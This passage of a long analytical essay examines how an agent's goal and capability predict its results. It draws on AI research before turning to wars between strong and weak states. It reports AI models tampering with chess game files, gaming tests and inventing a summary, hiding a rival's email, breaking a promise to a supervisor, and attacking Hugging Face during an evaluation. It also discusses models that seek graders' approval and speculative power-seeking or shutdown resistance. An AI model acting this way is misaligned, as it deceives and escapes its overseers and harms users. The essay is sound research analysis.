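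Longer reasoning may not be the cause. When the researchers set the models to reason more, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions, and we could learn little about the models from it. The experiment doesn't rule this out, so unusually long reasoning is better treated as a warning sign than as the cause.

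Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it consistently.

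In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) calls the paper's emphasis on model size selective. He notes that in Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. He also objects that the smallest networks in the imitation experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. A co-author replied that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors more coherent, and that the result for longer tasks was much firmer. The revised summary by Hägele and colleagues accordingly calls the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent", which fits the data better than saying that cleverer models are generally less coherent.

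### From exam answers to goals

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Critics doubt that exam answers can support this inference, because a model might answer a chemistry question differently every time and still work towards the same end throughout a long project. The researchers also acknowledge that they can calculate error-incoherence only when there is a known right answer, which rules out hidden and open-ended goals.

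RobertM asks readers to imagine a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all its error is variance, but its total error is so small that it would be very effective at whatever it was doing. He adds that a broken model that gives one answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. The paper's researchers replied that the nearly perfect model would still be safer than one with mostly consistent errors, because its errors wouldn't all serve the same wrong goal. They conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. They now use "error-incoherence" to make clear that they mean only the errors.

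A model can make more mistakes without variance making up a larger share of its error. In the table, error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when a model goes from choosing one wrong answer 10 per cent of the time to choosing it 90 per cent of the time. This answers a reader who called the main result trivial because harder tasks naturally bring more mistakes. Another reader pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random, as in poker, where a player who always bet the same way with the same cards would be easy to exploit. This is a good reason not to apply the measure to a player's moves, but it doesn't affect the exam results, because nobody gains by varying the answer to a question with one right answer.

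Random errors are also easier to remove than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups. Averaging *E* answers divided the variance by *E* and left the bias unchanged. If squared bias is 0.2 and variance is 0.6, averaging four answers cuts the total error from 0.8 to 0.35. A user can average answers to exam questions, but not actions that change the world at each step of a task, such as deleting a file.

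### Wrong moves and wrong beliefs

A model may also fail because it represents its situation incorrectly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square, one step at a time. It moved along a shortest path in 97 per cent of its moves on grids 7 squares wide and 79 per cent on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

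The researchers also added a key to some grids. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually matter in games. Despite the distraction, it reached the goal in 99 per cent of these runs.

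To study the model's beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained a small separate network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry and got about 70 per cent of the squares right. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed maps. This suggests that many moves that seemed to stray from the goal were mistakes about where things were.

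That figure may exaggerate the role of mistaken beliefs. The model has only four possible moves, so even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right by chance. Also, changing the activity in one layer of the model didn't change its moves, so it isn't clear that the model uses the map in the form the researchers recovered.

An agent can also act correctly on its beliefs and still fail to pursue its goal steadily. When Gemini 1.5 Pro stacked blocks after measuring each one once, its choice may have been sensible given those readings, but it had stopped measuring too soon. The grid experiment couldn't reveal this kind of failure because the model could see the whole grid from the start.

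### Newer models

The tower experiment used models from early 2025 or earlier, and the main tests of error-incoherence date from that summer. Later research suggests some of the same weaknesses remain. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, which scored only 61.7 to 62.7 for gathering the necessary evidence. Opus 5 scored 75 for the correctness of what it produced, but 58 for completing everything the task required.

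*ACCORD* (2026) examined 60 failures by agents using GPT-5-mini, 30 from simulated household chores and 30 from everyday apps. In 8 of the household failures and 11 of the app failures, the agent acted before getting information it needed, which closely resembles stacking a block after one reading. For example, some agents found the right file but guessed its format instead of opening it.

A more basic failure is to keep acting without a goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) stopped agents partway through a task and replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder. Some agents wrote that they no longer had a task, but still took another action instead of asking what to do. In such cases, the earlier steps seem to guide the agent more than the stated goal does.

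None of these tests measured the models' abilities separately, so we can't calculate a goal-directedness ratio from them. An agent that gathers too little evidence may not know how to find more. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, finds that success at individual steps often doesn't carry over to whole tasks, but compounding errors explain some of this. Even with full effort, an agent that gets each of twenty steps right 95 per cent of the time will finish only 36 per cent of its tasks without an error (0.95 to the power of 20).

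Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found only modest consistency, even in the leading models of the time. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. *Latent Coherence* (2026) provides evidence against a general link between long reasoning and inconsistency. It tested seven models for a different kind of coherence, whether each model's probability estimates agreed with one another. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but rewording a question so that a model reasoned more did not make the model more or less coherent.

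### What unsteadiness does to a forecast

Suppose a model has already found the tallest block and must choose between a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block to put on top. If it takes one reading of each, it chooses wrongly 20 per cent of the time. The expected height of its tower falls by 0.2 cm, while the standard deviation rises from zero to 0.4 cm. More generally, if a mistake has probability *p* and costs *d*, then

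fall in the expected result = *p* × *d*

standard deviation = *d* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

The standard deviation of the loss is larger than the expected loss whenever the mistake happens less than half the time. On a single task, occasional lapses therefore widen the range of likely results more than they lower the expected one. Over many tasks, the expected loss grows faster than the standard deviation, which is also why a small edge in poker eventually shows. After a hundred such towers, the expected total loss is 20 cm, with a standard deviation of only 4 cm. Someone forecasting a model's average performance should therefore lower the forecast, while someone forecasting one important task should mainly be less confident.

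In either case, if the model's failures are scattered, the forecaster has no particular failure to predict in place of success. If a model reaches its goal 70 per cent of the time and its failures are spread evenly over three other results, success is still seven times as likely as any one of them. But if training has given the model a different goal, which it pursues consistently, one of those other results may be the most likely.

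## Agents with the wrong goal: when the forecast starts from what the designers wanted

An agent that steadily pursues a goal its designers never intended doesn't become more useful to them as it improves. If the two goals conflict, the agent may still accidentally produce the result they wanted while it is clumsy, but it rarely will once it is skilled. A forecaster who relies on the designers' intentions will grow more confident as the agent improves but be wrong more often.

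Two game-playing agents acquired the wrong goal for different reasons. Their designers trained both with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and adjusts itself to earn more. One agent was rewarded for the wrong thing, while the other learned a different goal even though its reward was right.

### The boat that circled for points

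In the computer game CoastRunners, most players try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, so they trained an agent to maximise the score.

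Someone who knows only the stated goal would predict that a well-trained agent will finish the course, and will finish faster with more training. The scoring rules suggest instead that the agent will do whatever earns the most points. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

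Circling the lagoon can score more than a perfect run of the course. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each, so a perfect run earns 400 points. If each circle earns 30, fourteen circles earn 420, and the boat can keep circling for as long as the game lasts.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for steps on the way to the real aim. Shaping rewards make learning easier, but they can change which behaviour earns the most. One way to avoid this is to give points for progress along the course and deduct the same number when the boat loses that progress. A boat that circled back to where it started would then gain no points overall.

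Anyone who read the scoring rules beforehand could have predicted a high score and would have had a reason to doubt that the boat would finish, but they could not have foreseen the lagoon. Predicting the result from goal and capability worked well for anyone who started from the agent's actual goal.

### The coin that moved

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on widely varied levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Agents earned points only for reaching the coin, which was worth 10, so the reward matched the designers' aim exactly.

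The researchers then moved the coin to random places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is what we would expect if the agent had learned to run to the right, in which case it would also dodge the obstacles as skilfully as before. A forecast based on the stated goal would have had the agent head for the coin wherever it was.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Reading the reward rules in advance would have helped people predict what the boat did, since it earned a high reward, but would have misled them about the CoinRun agent, which earned a low one.

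An agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins on the way, so its success rate alone can make it look like a mediocre coin collector. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

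In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result, in which an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. Before relying on a stated goal, a forecaster should therefore ask whether training ever separated it from simpler goals that would otherwise have earned the same reward.

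Sometimes even the right goal is unclear from the training. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both choices fit the training, so only the designers could say whether they had meant the colour or the shape.

### Why capability adds to the error

Let *k* be the probability that the forecaster has the agent's goal right. Let *p* be the chance that the agent achieves that goal if it is pursuing it, and *q* the chance that the same result comes about anyway if the agent is pursuing something else. Then

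probability of the predicted result = *k* × *p* + (1 − *k*) × *q*

Suppose *k* is 0.8. For a mediocre agent, *p* might be 0.7 and *q* 0.4, because it often fails at its own goal and produces other results by accident. The predicted result then has a probability of 0.64. For a very capable agent whose other possible goals conflict with the predicted one, *p* might be 0.99 and *q* 0.01, which raises the probability to about 0.79.

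A forecaster who was certain of the goal would have predicted 0.7 for the mediocre agent, which is 0.06 too high, and 0.99 for the capable one, which is about 0.20 too high. Further gains in capability barely change the probability, which stays close to *k*. The CoinRun agent is a milder case because the coin and the end of the level are often in the same direction, and *q* was more than a half.

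### Language models told to beat a chess engine

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2025 in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. None of the models could win by playing well. Each worked through a command line, which let it make moves and also reach the files that ran the game.

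Some models tampered with those files, for example by replacing the position on the board with one they were winning. Without any hint from the researchers, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper in 37 per cent of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent. Only o1-preview won this way, in 6 per cent of its games. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which do not reason at length before answering, tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

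Someone who assumed legal play and compared the players' strength would have predicted that o1-preview would lose. That forecast would have been right about the result in 94 per cent of its games, but wrong about what the model was doing in more than a third of them. It would have been right so often mainly because the model was bad at tampering. A model equally inclined to tamper but better at it would have won more often, and a forecaster who considered only chess would not have understood why.

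Whether these models had the wrong goal is debatable. They had a text box in which to think before each move, and Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) quotes o1-preview reasoning, in a losing position, that its task was to beat the engine and "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". On that reading, the model pursued the stated goal literally, and the researchers had left the outcome class too wide. The researchers had also set a task with no honest way to succeed, so the results may provide little evidence about tasks that have one. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) also criticize the study, in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, for covering a single toy setting.

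### How often models exploit their instructions

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings. They count a model as *gaming its specification* when it scores highly on the test by doing something its developers or users did not intend. Many researchers call this *reward hacking*.

In one setting, a model has to record the day's confirmed sales but cannot reach its quota without logging an invalid one. In another, it has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and the test checks only whether each answer has the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the test's code and then invented a summary of the missing article. In a third, the model sorts a user's emails, one of which recommends a better email assistant. The researchers measure how much more often the model hides that email than a similar one about a different product.

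All the leading 2025 models tested exploited at least some of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often. The rates depended heavily on the setting, so a model's average across all eight is a poor forecast of its behavior on any particular job.

The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model had received additional reinforcement learning for reasoning, and it gamed its specification more often than the first. The relative increase ranged from 32 to 170 per cent; an increase of 170 per cent would take a rate of 10 per cent to 27 per cent. Averaged across models, the increase was 43 per cent in settings without coding and 301 per cent in settings with coding, perhaps because much of the additional training consisted of coding problems.

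Part of the increase seems to come from skill. Before the additional training, some models made too little progress on the harder tasks to be able to cheat, so their low cheating rates were not evidence of good intentions. More reasoning during the task had a weaker effect. Every model gamed its specification more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of the six the margins of error overlapped.

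The researchers also told the models explicitly not to use the exploit, which helps with the ambiguity in the chess study. In the sales setting, this brought the rate of exploit use close to zero, so the models may have misunderstood what the company allowed. The instruction made much less difference in programming tasks with one incorrect test, so misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation there. Users usually can't give such an instruction in ordinary work, because they would need to know the exploit in advance.

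The researchers told models to skip any task they could not do, which worked well in some cases. With that instruction, at most 7 per cent of Grok's runs and under 3 per cent of every other model's contained an invented summary. A forecaster should therefore check whether the agent has an acceptable way to report failure.

An agent's interest in its score can also matter outside such tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The evaluation group METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

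### Predicting the damage from an incomplete objective

A forecaster who knows that an agent has the wrong goal can still predict a lot. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens, under certain assumptions, to the things an objective leaves out.

In their model, people value several quantities and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so once the agent has used them all, it can raise one quantity only by lowering another. Each quantity has a minimum. The agent's objective rises with some of the quantities and doesn't depend on the rest, and the agent eventually raises that objective as high as the resources allow.

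If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every ignored quantity ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured quantity, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. A smaller version has two valued quantities, revenue and well-being, and measures only revenue. Let the total value be their sum, let neither fall below zero, and let the resource limit be

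revenue² + well-being² ≤ 100

| Revenue | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The system starts in the top row and moves down. At first its owners benefit, because well-being is plentiful and giving up a little of it brings a lot of revenue. The total peaks at about 14.1, when revenue and well-being are both about 7.1. After that, each gain in revenue is smaller than the loss of well-being it causes, and the last 0.4 of revenue reduces well-being by 2.8.

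The owners would have been better off with a weak agent that got stuck halfway than with one that finished the job. A forecaster who knew that only revenue counted could have predicted the final state from the beginning, whatever the starting point. Someone who forecast from the stated aim of helping users and owners might have taken the early results as confirmation.

The harm in this example stops when well-being reaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger theorem covers cases in which an ignored quantity can fall much further. It requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of total value, however low, the agent will end up below that level if the ignored quantity's minimum is low enough.

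These conclusions assume that the quantities compete. If revenue falls when unhappy users leave, an agent that maximises revenue has a reason to keep users fairly happy. The conclusions also assume that the agent finishes optimising, which is a strong assumption given how many of the tower-building models stopped measuring too early. The theorem describes the outcome an agent approaches if it keeps optimising, so a forecast for a real system needs a separate estimate of how close it will get to that outcome.

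Two remedies change the forecast within the model. The first is to require the agent to leave every unmeasured quantity unchanged. It can then do no harm by raising the measured ones, but in the example it could also do no good, because the system starts with no spare resources. The second is for the owners to revise the objective as they go, for instance by halting the agent once both quantities are about 7.1. Revising the objective works only if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with the revisions.

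### Inferring a goal from behaviour

With CoastRunners and the recommendation system, forecasters could read the objective, but often they can only infer it from an agent's behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this inference is impossible without some assumption about how rational the agent is.

An agent can be described by a *reward function*, which specifies how much it values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. If a chess player loses every game, every move is consistent with wanting to win but playing terribly, and also with wanting to lose and being very good at it.

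The same trick works for any behaviour and any reward function, because one can always invent a planner that connects them. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme pairs that fit everything an agent does:

- It values nothing, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever it values.
- It values exactly the action it takes at each moment, and it is perfectly rational.
- It values every action except the one it takes, and it always chooses the worst option by its own standards.

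Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of planner and values. Once a program contains the agent's behaviour, each of the extreme pairs needs only a short addition. A realistic account of a person needs far more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for something, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a realistic account from its exact opposite, since reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the program.

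The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express the basic steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support their claim that a realistic account of a person must be more complex than the extreme pairs, but they don't prove it. Yet people often agree about what somebody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions* about what people tend to value and what counts as a mistake, which nobody could have learned from behaviour alone.

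The result is less of a problem for forecasting than it first appears, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation and so has nothing left to predict. A real forecaster has seen only some of the agent's behaviour, and explanations that fit that behaviour may imply different behaviour in other situations. For example, after taking lessons, the losing chess player should start losing less if they want to win, but not if they want to lose.

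Uncertainty about an agent's goal makes its capability margin hard to estimate. A rating, for example, measures how good someone is at winning only if that person has been trying to win. A forecaster can't infer either the goal or the capability from past results without already having a view of the other.

### Evidence that breaks the circle

To support a forecast, the goal has to come from evidence other than the result being forecast. If we conclude that the boat wanted to circle the lagoon only because we watched it circle, we could have explained any other behavior the same way, so the explanation predicts nothing. Dennett's example of a lectern that stays put because it wants to has the same problem.

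The scoring rules of CoastRunners were evidence of this kind because they existed before the agent did. We can also check Bostrom's grounds for prediction, such as the designers' competence, in advance. But CoinRun shows that even a correct reward may be consistent with several goals, and then the best evidence comes from situations where those goals lead to different actions.

Langosco and colleagues made such a test for the agent that ran past the coin. It might have learned to move right or to move to the wall at the end of the level, and both goals fitted everything it had done so far. The researchers built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. An agent whose goal was the wall would have stopped there or come back to it. This one kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

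The test also showed that looking inside an agent for its goal can mislead. During training, the CoinRun agent used a second component, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward each situation would lead to. The critic gave its highest values to situations where the agent was touching the wall, so someone who read the goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stay there.

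Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent was pursuing any goal at all. They compared how probable its path would be if it were heading to some square on a grid with how probable it would be if it were a program following fixed rules. When they moved the goal, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent still heading for the old position was goal-directed. It gave 0.07 for a program that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings.

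*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models try to please whatever grades them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed and checked whether its behaviour followed. They trained two copies of the model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain style of programming while the company's leaders prefer the opposite style, and the other copy read the reverse.

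In both copies, a model should follow the supposed preference of whomever it serves, the leaders or the grader. The *grader gap* is how much more often the copy that believes graders like the style uses it than the other copy does. If the first uses it 80 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Comparing two copies with opposed beliefs deals with the worry that reading about a style simply makes a model use it more.

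Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of an OpenAI model during reinforcement learning. The gap tended to grow during training, while the model's choices between other authorities changed little. A late version's honesty also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

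The researchers checked the method on models whose inclinations they knew. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. That version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. This is much better evidence of a goal than a list of past exploits, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. The evidence applies to versions of the OpenAI model that had no safety training, so it does not give a rate for the products people use.

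### Forecasting from means that serve many goals

When the evidence leaves several goals possible, a forecaster can look for actions that would help with all of them. Whether the CoinRun agent wants to reach the coin or the end of the level, it has to stay out of the lava. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent wants the coin, a 40 per cent chance that it wants the end of the level, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a goal for which survival is irrelevant. The forecaster can then be about 90 per cent sure that a skilled agent will avoid the lava, but will have little idea where it will finish.

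This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's convergent instrumental reasons, means useful for nearly any end. Langosco and colleagues apply it to advanced systems, warning that one with the wrong goal may seek power, deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down. Their experiments don't test this. Their agent avoided obstacles in the new levels, but it had learned to do so in training, where it had to get past them to reach the coin. Its success is therefore weak evidence that agents work out useful means for themselves.

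The CoastRunners boat shows the risk of applying the idea too quickly. The agent repeatedly crashed the boat and set it on fire, yet still beat the human scores, even though an undamaged boat seems useful for almost anything one might want in a race. What counts as a useful means depends on the environment and on which goals the forecaster considers likely, and a list of goals that sounds universal may include only those that people find natural.

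Trained agents can also keep seeking a means to a goal after it stops being useful. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A forecaster who assumed it would collect keys only while they were useful would have correctly predicted that it would collect some, but would have expected it to stop too soon.

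The same reasoning can make it harder to discover the goal. A model that understands that training will change models that score badly has a reason to score well, whatever its goal. We should then expect good behaviour both from a model that shares its designers' aims and from one that is protecting different aims. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose. A forecaster could predict that either model will behave well while a grader can still affect it, but would need other evidence to predict what it will do afterwards.

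## Wars between strong and weak states: measured power and unclear victory

Governments usually announce their war aims, and the Correlates of War project's data cover wars since 1816, so we can check how often the side with far more power gets what it wants. That side fails more often than its advantage would suggest. The usual measures of power leave out much of what wins wars, and many war aims require the enemy to change its behaviour, which a stronger army can't always force.

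### Counting a country's strength

The project's standard index is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's CINC score is the average of its shares of the world total for each of the six components, and can range from 0 to 1.

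Suppose a country has 20 per cent of the world's military spending, 5 per cent of its soldiers, 25 per cent of its iron and steel, 20 per cent of its energy consumption, 6 per cent of its people and 8 per cent of its city dwellers. These add up to 84, so its score is 0.14. To compare two countries, researchers often use the *capability ratio*:

capability ratio of A = CINC of A / (CINC of A + CINC of B)

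Against an opponent with a score of 0.01, the country in the example has a ratio of 0.14/0.15, or 0.93. The calculation doesn't use the results of any wars, so 0.93 isn't an estimate of the country's chance of winning. A CINC score doesn't measure how well a country's generals use what they have, so it is closer to a count of the pieces on a chessboard than to an Elo rating, which is calculated from past games.

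The index can also mismeasure the resources themselves. It counts a large, poor population as a strength, although the state has to feed and police those people before it can send anything abroad. Beckley (2018) subtracts such costs in *The Power of Nations* and reports that this net measure predicts the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years better than gross measures do.

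### How well the ratio predicts

In the most direct test, *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) used the capability ratio to predict the outcomes of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They found the ratio "barely better than random guessing".

Carroll and Kenkel then gave the same data to a machine-learning program, which learned from how past disputes had ended and could weigh the six components separately instead of averaging them. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score estimates the probability that one country would beat another if they fought. They report that it predicts outcomes about ten times better than the ratio.

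How good a forecast is depends on how we score it. A common method is *log loss*, which penalises a forecaster by −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability they gave to what actually happened. Someone who says 50 per cent every time has an average loss of 0.693. A forecaster who says 55 per cent and is right 55 per cent of the time cuts that loss by 0.7 per cent. Saying 66 per cent and being right 66 per cent of the time cuts it by 7.5 per cent, about ten times as much, but the forecaster is still wrong about a third of the time. A measure can therefore predict outcomes far better than the capability ratio and still leave a lot of doubt about any one dispute.

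Carroll and Kenkel also replaced the usual measure with DOE scores in 18 earlier studies that controlled for power. The new scores usually fitted better, including on data not used to fit the models. *The Balance of Power and War* treats the choice of measure as less important, since the various measures of power are strongly correlated. Both can be right, because two measures may agree about most pairs of countries, which never fight each other, and disagree about the few that do.

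The DOE result shows that the six components contain more information than the ratio captures. Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) argues that the components also leave out the most important factor, which is how armies use their forces. Biddle, an American political scientist, found that having more people, money or soldiers than the enemy predicted victory in war little better than a coin toss. He argues that it matters especially whether armies can survive modern firepower through cover, dispersal and close cooperation between infantry, tanks and artillery. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, for instance, British armoured divisions with a large advantage in tanks and aircraft failed to break through German defences arranged in depth.

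Predicting a war's result from each side's goal and capability requires a measure of how good each side is at the contest. Counting steel and soldiers may be a poor measure, so the capability ratio's weak record doesn't refute this kind of inference. But nobody had a much better number when most of these wars began.

### When the weaker side wins

If power affects who wins, the effect should be clearest in wars where the imbalance is large. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, collected such wars from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and called the war *asymmetric* if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

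This threshold is lower than it sounds, because the measure multiplies two quantities. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy has about ten times the power by this measure, or five times after the halving. Many of the wars were far more unequal, but the definition also includes some whose outcome an informed observer might have thought fairly uncertain.

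The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars, and its share grew over the two centuries, especially after 1950. Arreguín-Toft attributes both facts to the match between the two sides' strategies. A *direct* strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, as in an ordinary invasion or a defence of the border. An *indirect* strategy targets the enemy's will to keep fighting. The weaker side does this through guerrilla war, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, which includes attacks on civilians and some bombing campaigns.

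He argues that when both sides choose the same approach, the weaker side has no protection from the stronger side's power. When their approaches differ, the war drags on, which favours the weaker side. This fits the data, in which strong states won 76 per cent of the wars where the approaches matched and weak states won 63 per cent of those where they differed. Wars lasted 2.7 years on average when the approaches matched and 4.9 years when they differed.

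| Period | Asymmetric wars | Share with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 6% |
| 1850–99 | 69 | 10% |
| 1900–49 | 31 | 16% |
| 1950–98 | 36 | 22% |

The percentages in the table imply that the two sides used opposite approaches in only 22 of the 170 wars. The weaker side won about 14 of those and about 36 of the other 148, so most upsets happened in wars where the theory predicts that the stronger side will win. The growing share of wars with opposite approaches can't by itself explain a large rise in the weaker side's share of victories. If the weaker side's winning rate in each type of war had stayed fixed, its overall share would have risen only from about 26 per cent in the first period to 33 per cent in the last.

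Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. This is fair if the question is whether the strong side got what it wanted, but it overstates how often the weak side won. It may also exaggerate the rise in weak-side victories over time, because a war still going on in 1998 can appear only in the last period.

The coding of strategies is more troubling. One of his tests for classing a bombing campaign as barbarism is whether the attacker accepted civilian deaths after its own damage reports had cast serious doubt on whether the bombing worked. A campaign that worked would not meet this test, so failure helps determine the label that is then used to explain it. Where the sides changed strategy during a war, he used the final pairing of strategies, which nobody could have known at the start. He considers this a harder test for his theory, since strong states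 have more means to adapt, but it makes the figures less useful for forecasts made before a war begins.

The results also depend on which conflicts are counted. The data include only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. A weak state that expects to lose will often give in, as Denmark did within hours of the German invasion in April 1940. Power may therefore settle many disputes without a war, leaving the data with cases where the weaker side saw some reason to resist. Arreguín-Toft also acknowledges that for many civil and colonial wars nobody recorded the forces or the strategies, and he left out the few wars in which the balance of forces changed dramatically.

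### What force can take and what the enemy must give

Patricia Sullivan, a political scientist then at the University of Georgia, started from the strong side's aim instead of its strategy. Some aims, such as seizing a port or driving a government from the capital, require no cooperation from the enemy once its forces can no longer resist. Others depend on the enemy's decision, even if the stronger army can hurt it for refusing. For example, the enemy may have to stop arming rebels in a neighboring country or accept a peace settlement.

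Sullivan (2007) argues in *War Aims and War Outcomes* that a state can better estimate what victory will take in lives and money when force can secure its objective than when the objective depends on the enemy's compliance. Military strength matters most when force can take the objective, and governments can roughly count tanks and aircraft beforehand. The more the objective depends on compliance, the more the enemy's resolve matters. Resolve is hard to observe from outside, and a government that would give in quickly has a reason to appear determined.

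An invented example shows how this uncertainty alone can cause defeats. Suppose a strong state will accept losses of up to 100, counting both lives and money. Taking a port will involve losses of between 40 and 60, so the state is sure to succeed. Making the enemy change a policy will involve losses of 10, 20, 40, 60 or 120, all equally likely, depending on how much the enemy can bear. The average loss is 50 for both goals, but when the goal is a policy change, there is a one in five chance that the enemy holds out beyond the strong state's limit and the strong state withdraws without achieving it.

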